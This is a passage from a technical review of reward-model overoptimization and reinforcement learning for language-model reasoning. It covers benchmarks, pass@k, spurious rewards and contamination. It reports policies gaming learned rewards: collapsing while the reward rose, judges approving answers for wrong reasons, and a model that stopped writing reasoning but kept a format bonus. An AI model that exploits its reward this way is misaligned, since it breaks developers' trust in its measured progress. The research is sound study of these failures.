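| Judge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.6 | 67.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 |
| 8B, no training as a judge | 77.7 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 48.8 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts only | 73.7 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 47.4 |
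| 8B, R-Align | 75.4 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 |
| 14B, no training as a judge | 76.1 | 64.1 | 59.5 | 50.5 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5 | 64.8 | 57.1 | 50.1 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.5 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 |

The paper's text gives 75.4 as a LiveCodeBench score, but its results table shows that this is the AIME 2024 score. The LiveCodeBench score was 51.5.

R-Align reduced the drop in scores but didn't make the policy better at reasoning. With every judge, the average of the four scores fell below the starting policy's. Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone made it worse for training the policy than leaving it untrained, and R-Align mostly just reversed that loss. The AIME results are also imprecise, since even the largest drop, from 67.6 to 58.3, amounts to only about three problems.

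All six policies improved considerably at chat, so the losses in reasoning look like another case of the alignment tax. The judges' training data included some mathematics and programming pairs, but the policies were trained on chat prompts, so the experiment is weaker evidence about policies trained on mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues used a similar remedy, multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched those of human annotators. Agreement with the human reasons rose from 25% to 37%. The resulting judge also improved a policy's results on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2, including by 7% in creative writing. These results don't show whether better reasons also lead to more accurate answers in mathematics.

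### Do benchmark scores give any warning?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers where one is known to be better, and count how often it scores the better answer higher. RewardBench is a widely used test of this kind. Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models on RewardBench, in best-of-16 selection, and in PPO training.

| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO |
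|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 60.5% | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 67.5% | 51.5% |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the least accurate policy. But every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the test used only 200 problems. The difference between 53% and 51% would then be four problems, a gap that chance could easily produce. The results in the table therefore don't establish that a better benchmark score makes a policy worse, though an extra 19 points on RewardBench brought no visible benefit.

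Best-of-16 was a somewhat better guide, since both 70B reward models did better than both 13B models, but it didn't predict that the two 70B models would differ by 6.5 points after training. The runs with 70B reward models also used a weaker KL penalty, so size wasn't the only difference between them and the 13B runs.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. Training a policy against Qwen3-14B improved its average performance, but training against RRM-32B made performance collapse, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs. RRM-32B had given more verdicts that were correct for the wrong reasons, 59% compared with 40% on HelpSteer3.

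Across the judges tested, verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average performance, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. But half of the tests in that average measure chat or general instruction following. For the six judges in the table above, HelpSteer3 scores correlate with the average of the four reasoning tests at about 0.44 for verdicts alone and 0.56 when the reasons must also be right. Six judges are too few to make either figure reliable, and the difference between them is small.

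Lai and colleagues also cite the RewardBench 2 paper, which found that scores on the benchmark tracked best-of-N performance closely but often failed to predict the results of RLHF. This makes sense because best-of-N picks from the starting policy's answers, while training changes the policy. A benchmark average can also be high even if a few of the highest rewards are badly wrong, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure reward variance. A more relevant test would be to sample many answers from the current policy to problems with known solutions, then check how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

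### What the remedies achieve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far policies moved from their starting point but didn't raise the best gold score they could reach. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score with or without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Ivison and colleagues found that the penalty mattered more for weaker reward models. Performance dropped sharply as they weakened the penalty with the 13B reward model, while the 70B model worked well with a lower setting. A weaker penalty also lowered GSM8K accuracy, but GPT-4 preferred the policy's chat answers more often. When they trained for three passes through the prompts, GSM8K accuracy again fell as chat results improved. When to stop training therefore depends on which ability the developer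 wants to improve.

Accuracy can also fall while the KL divergence stays small. In the legal experiment, the divergence was only 0.007 when accuracy had fallen to 33%. That figure may be an average per token, as in many training logs, in which case the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. Either way, a test on 84 questions showed the drop more clearly than the KL divergence did. Early stopping needs such a test, but a few hundred problems with known answers may be enough to catch a large drop.

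Updating the reward model during training had the largest measured effect. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, it turned a 16-point loss into a 3-point gain. At each training step, they had another language model rewrite a solution accepted by the rule-based checker so that it reached a wrong answer, then trained the reward model to score the original higher. They used only accepted solutions as correct examples because 96% of these were right, although the checker missed more than a third of correct answers. The final policy scored just half a point higher than one trained with the checker alone, so the experiment is good evidence that updating prevents a collapse but weak evidence that the reward model is worth adding.

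Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If k reward models each guide an equal part of the distance d, the gain increases by βd log k. In the earlier example, a policy that travels a distance of 10 with one reward model gains 0.39. Replacing the reward model halfway raises the gain to 1.78, because each half gains 0.89 over a distance of 5. They didn't test this result, which assumes that each new reward model works as well as the first. It also doesn't apply to policies that restart from the same weights each round, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiment.

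An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can use the lowest score as the reward. If each of three models wrongly accepts one solution in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three wrongly accept only one in a billion. But real judges often make the same mistakes, as Iyengar's did, and an ensemble would do little to correct those. An ensemble is therefore likely to help most when its models were trained on different data or started from different base models.

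*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for answer length, a superficial feature, didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Calibration adjusts a reward model's scores to match real probabilities, but it usually leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a wrong answer that ranked first still ranks first. It helps a developer decide how much to trust a score or how to combine it with another reward. In training without normalization, it can also change the strength of the KL penalty, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient.

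## Is the gain an improvement in reasoning?

A higher score may mean that the policy more reliably finds answers it could already reach, that it solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that its written reasoning is sounder. There is good evidence for the first. Policies do solve some new problems, but they can also stop solving others, sometimes more than they gain. Whether the written reasoning becomes sounder depends on the reward. A learned reward may improve it more than a check of the final answer does, but the main comparison covers only a few hundred solutions, and the people who rated them often disagreed.

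### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps separate the first two claims. Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, the policy solves each of six problems in 30% of its attempts and each of the other four in 5%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The table shows the expected share of problems solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
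|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 4 | 53% | 60% |
| 16 | 82% | 61% |
| 64 | 98% | 62% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 86% |

The trained policy does far better with a single attempt, but the untrained policy solves more problems when each gets six or more. The trained policy can still solve many of the four hard problems given 1,024 attempts. Pass@k therefore measures what a policy can solve within k attempts, and a policy that fails a problem at k = 64 may still solve it with more.

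Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that k samples picked from the n include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If two of eight samples are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

### The case that training only sharpens the policy

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing of the curves in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained on GSM8K and MATH with GRPO and an answer checker. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32B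 base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. When they trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

On Minerva, training increased the number of problems that the 7B policy almost always solved, but also the number that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained policy solved. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The trained policy's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model is most likely to write. The perplexity test used only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of solved problems.

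A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach correct answers by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the correct answer on problems a policy solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained policy to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of the six problems they could classify, and the trained policy for four of six. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

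The choice of training algorithm made little difference. With all six tested, including PPO and GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Making the trained model's sampling more random recovered only part of the lost range of solvable problems. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point.

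By contrast, training a 7B model to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 raised its whole pass@k curve. This makes sense because a stronger model's solutions can contain methods the 7B model has never used, whereas a checker only labels the 7B model's own answers as right or wrong.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overrates base models because it counts lucky answers. (This is not the Wen who ran the experiment on misled evaluators.) They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of k attempts has both the right answer and correct, complete reasoning.

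The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using an answer checker. An 8B language model judged every solution several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. By CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva, where many questions are about physics, whereas the training problems were all mathematics.

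The result depends heavily on the 8B judge. If the judge sometimes approves flawed reasoning, its errors probably favor the base model, which writes more flawed solutions with right answers, and the trained policy's true lead is larger. But the judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and may approve reasoning in that style more readily, which would favor the trained policy. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Yue and colleagues' reading of AIME solutions suggests the opposite result, though it covered only a handful of problems.

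### Problems gained and problems lost

Another reply is that most training runs stop too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports new reasoning patterns after prolonged training. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject and ended before real exploration began. The team also acknowledged a loss in pass@k, they write. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported higher pass@k up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

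Small values of k can't show whether a base model would catch up with its trained version if given more attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed ahead of their base models, but it only tested up to 16 attempts. Many of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed more than 16 to catch up.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had barely covered the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and programming tests don't meet the first condition, because models see a lot of this material in pretraining.

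The clearest evidence so far comes from counting individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a policy solved within 256 attempts during training. A noticeable share of the initially unsolved problems became solvable, both on problems like the training set and on a separate benchmark. A larger number went from solved to unsolved, so the gain wasn't visible in the average. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Without any training, a base model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 54% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256.

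In the same paper, pass@256 also rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts. Chance doesn't explain this result, which suggests that the losses come partly from continued training on problems the policy already solves. The dispute was still going on in mid-2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared with a title that answers Yue and colleagues' question.

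This debate is mostly about answer checkers, and there is less evidence on learned rewards. *DeepSeekMath* fits the first claim, since GRPO with a reward model raised single-attempt accuracy without raising the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. None of the pass@k experiments above tests whether a reward model's ability to rank failed attempts helps with unsolved problems.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

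Even a real gain in pass@1 may have little to do with what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct answers with progressively worse sources of reward. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
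| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Other model families responded differently. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with the spurious rewards and improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. The spurious rewards almost never helped Llama models.

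The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when rewarded for correct answers and 10.2 when rewarded at random. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The wrong answers still carried some useful information. Zhu and Kang later found that about a sixth of these labels were actually right. Shao and colleagues add that many wrong labels are close to the true value, so they reward reasoning that is mostly correct. They also note that a response can match a label only if it states a readable final answer, so even a wrong label rewards stating one.

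### How can a random reward teach anything?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards are as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability and affects increases and decreases unequally. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.90 and the limit is 20% in either direction. Clipping stops a decrease at 0.72, but it would stop an increase only at 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy under random rewards rose or fell by chance from run to run.

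One such tendency of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

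In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gain to contamination, the leaking of test problems into the model's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
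| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only part of the question. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in its earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

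The base model did much worse on MATH-500 when its prompt used the official chat format, which it hadn't learned in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain only brought it back to the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same concern about several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardized ones. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

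Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation either. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling memorized answers. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems also differ from MATH in other ways besides being new, so a habit that helps with MATH might not help with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers an explanation for why a model that had seen the answers had such limited accuracy at first, suggesting that the training switches it from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

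Gupta and Joshi describe a third explanation, in which strong models improve with random rewards whatever their family, and the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reports that when a version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. It reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So the prompt can bring out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

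### What a random-reward control adds

Comparing a trained policy only with the untrained model can overstate the reward model's contribution. Suppose training with a new reward model raises a policy's score by 25 points, and an otherwise identical run with random rewards raises it by 21. The reward model's judgements then account for about 4 points of the gain. The control run needs the same problems, prompt, algorithm and number of steps, since each of these can produce a gain by itself. It also needs to be repeated, because results from random-reward runs vary widely.

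Agnihotri and Kapoor's learned judge passed this test. Comparisons between two rewards on the same starting model are also less open to doubt, because both runs would include any gain that a random reward produces. The most doubtful gains are those that Qwen models made over their own starting scores on older tests such as MATH-500. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use few or no labels and found that the gains from these methods also often disappeared outside the Qwen family.

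### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The most direct evidence on the third claim for learned rewards comes from Uesato and colleagues, who measured trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which two raters found mistaken reasoning. An outcome reward model chose the answers for every policy in the table, so the rows differ in how the policy was trained.

| Starting policy | Reward in training | Average trace error | Both raters found a mistake | At least one did |
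|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Final-answer check | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Prompted with five examples | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | None | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Final-answer check | 3.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

For the policy that started with five examples, training against the reward model instead of the final answer cut the average trace error by more than half. But the whole difference comes from mistakes that only one rater noticed. If we count only mistakes that both raters found, the policy trained on final answers did slightly better, by about one solution in 200. For the fine-tuned policies, the choice of reward made almost no difference, presumably because those policies had already learned to write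 sound steps from thousands of examples.

Some of these mistakes are also more serious than others. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the policy trained on final answers had to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", which would confuse a student.

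### Why final-answer labels can teach good steps

A reward model trained only on final answers can improve reasoning more than checking those same answers does, probably because it learns from many solutions at once. A checker has to reward kennel solution D because its final answer is correct. A reward model estimates how often solutions like D turn out right, so if multiplying dogs by days usually leads to a wrong answer, it can give D a low score even though D itself was labeled "correct".

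Uesato and colleagues' measurements support this. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time. Some disagreement with the final-answer labels is unavoidable, because the error in the third line of kennel solution B can't be predicted from the first two. But Uesato and colleagues saw similar results when they looked only at the last step, where nothing is left to predict. They suspect that recognizing correct steps is easier to learn than working out the answer independently.

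When the reward model chose among the fine-tuned policy's solutions, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Both figures cover only solutions with right answers, so a reward model that only recognized right answers couldn't have caused the drop.

Answer checkers can also favor sound reasoning, though less directly. Wen and colleagues prove that if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely on average. Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions are sound, and sound solutions are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. In a large group of sampled solutions, the average advantage is +0.97 for a sound solution and −0.24 for an unsound one. In their training run, the share of right answers that were reached by sound reasoning started rising in the first steps. But even when the policy was getting nearly all the easy training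 problems right, a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

The same condition explains why a reward model's ability to recognize good steps may not carry over to other subjects, as Uesato and colleagues warn. Where wrong steps often lead to the right answer, neither a checker nor a reward model trained on final-answer labels is likely to penalize them.

### The same accuracy with different reasoning

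A task with only two possible answers is an extreme case, because even worthless reasoning is right half the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. The reward came from the known result, plus small bonuses for format, and not from a learned reward model. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

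| Training | Accuracy | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers only | 77.1% | None |
| Imitating a small set of explanations | 37.5% | Not described |
| The same, then DAPO | 71.4% | Coherent |
| The same, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | Superficial |
| DAPO without explanations first | 72.7% | Incoherent or missing |

The policy that went straight to reinforcement learning stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the format bonus. When Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Training with Dr. GRPO, another GRPO variant, led to ever shorter explanations. One said that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions included no dates. These judgements come from reading the outputs, without a measured error rate. But the two policies that first imitated explanations had exactly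 the same overall accuracy, though only one gave coherent reasons for its predictions.
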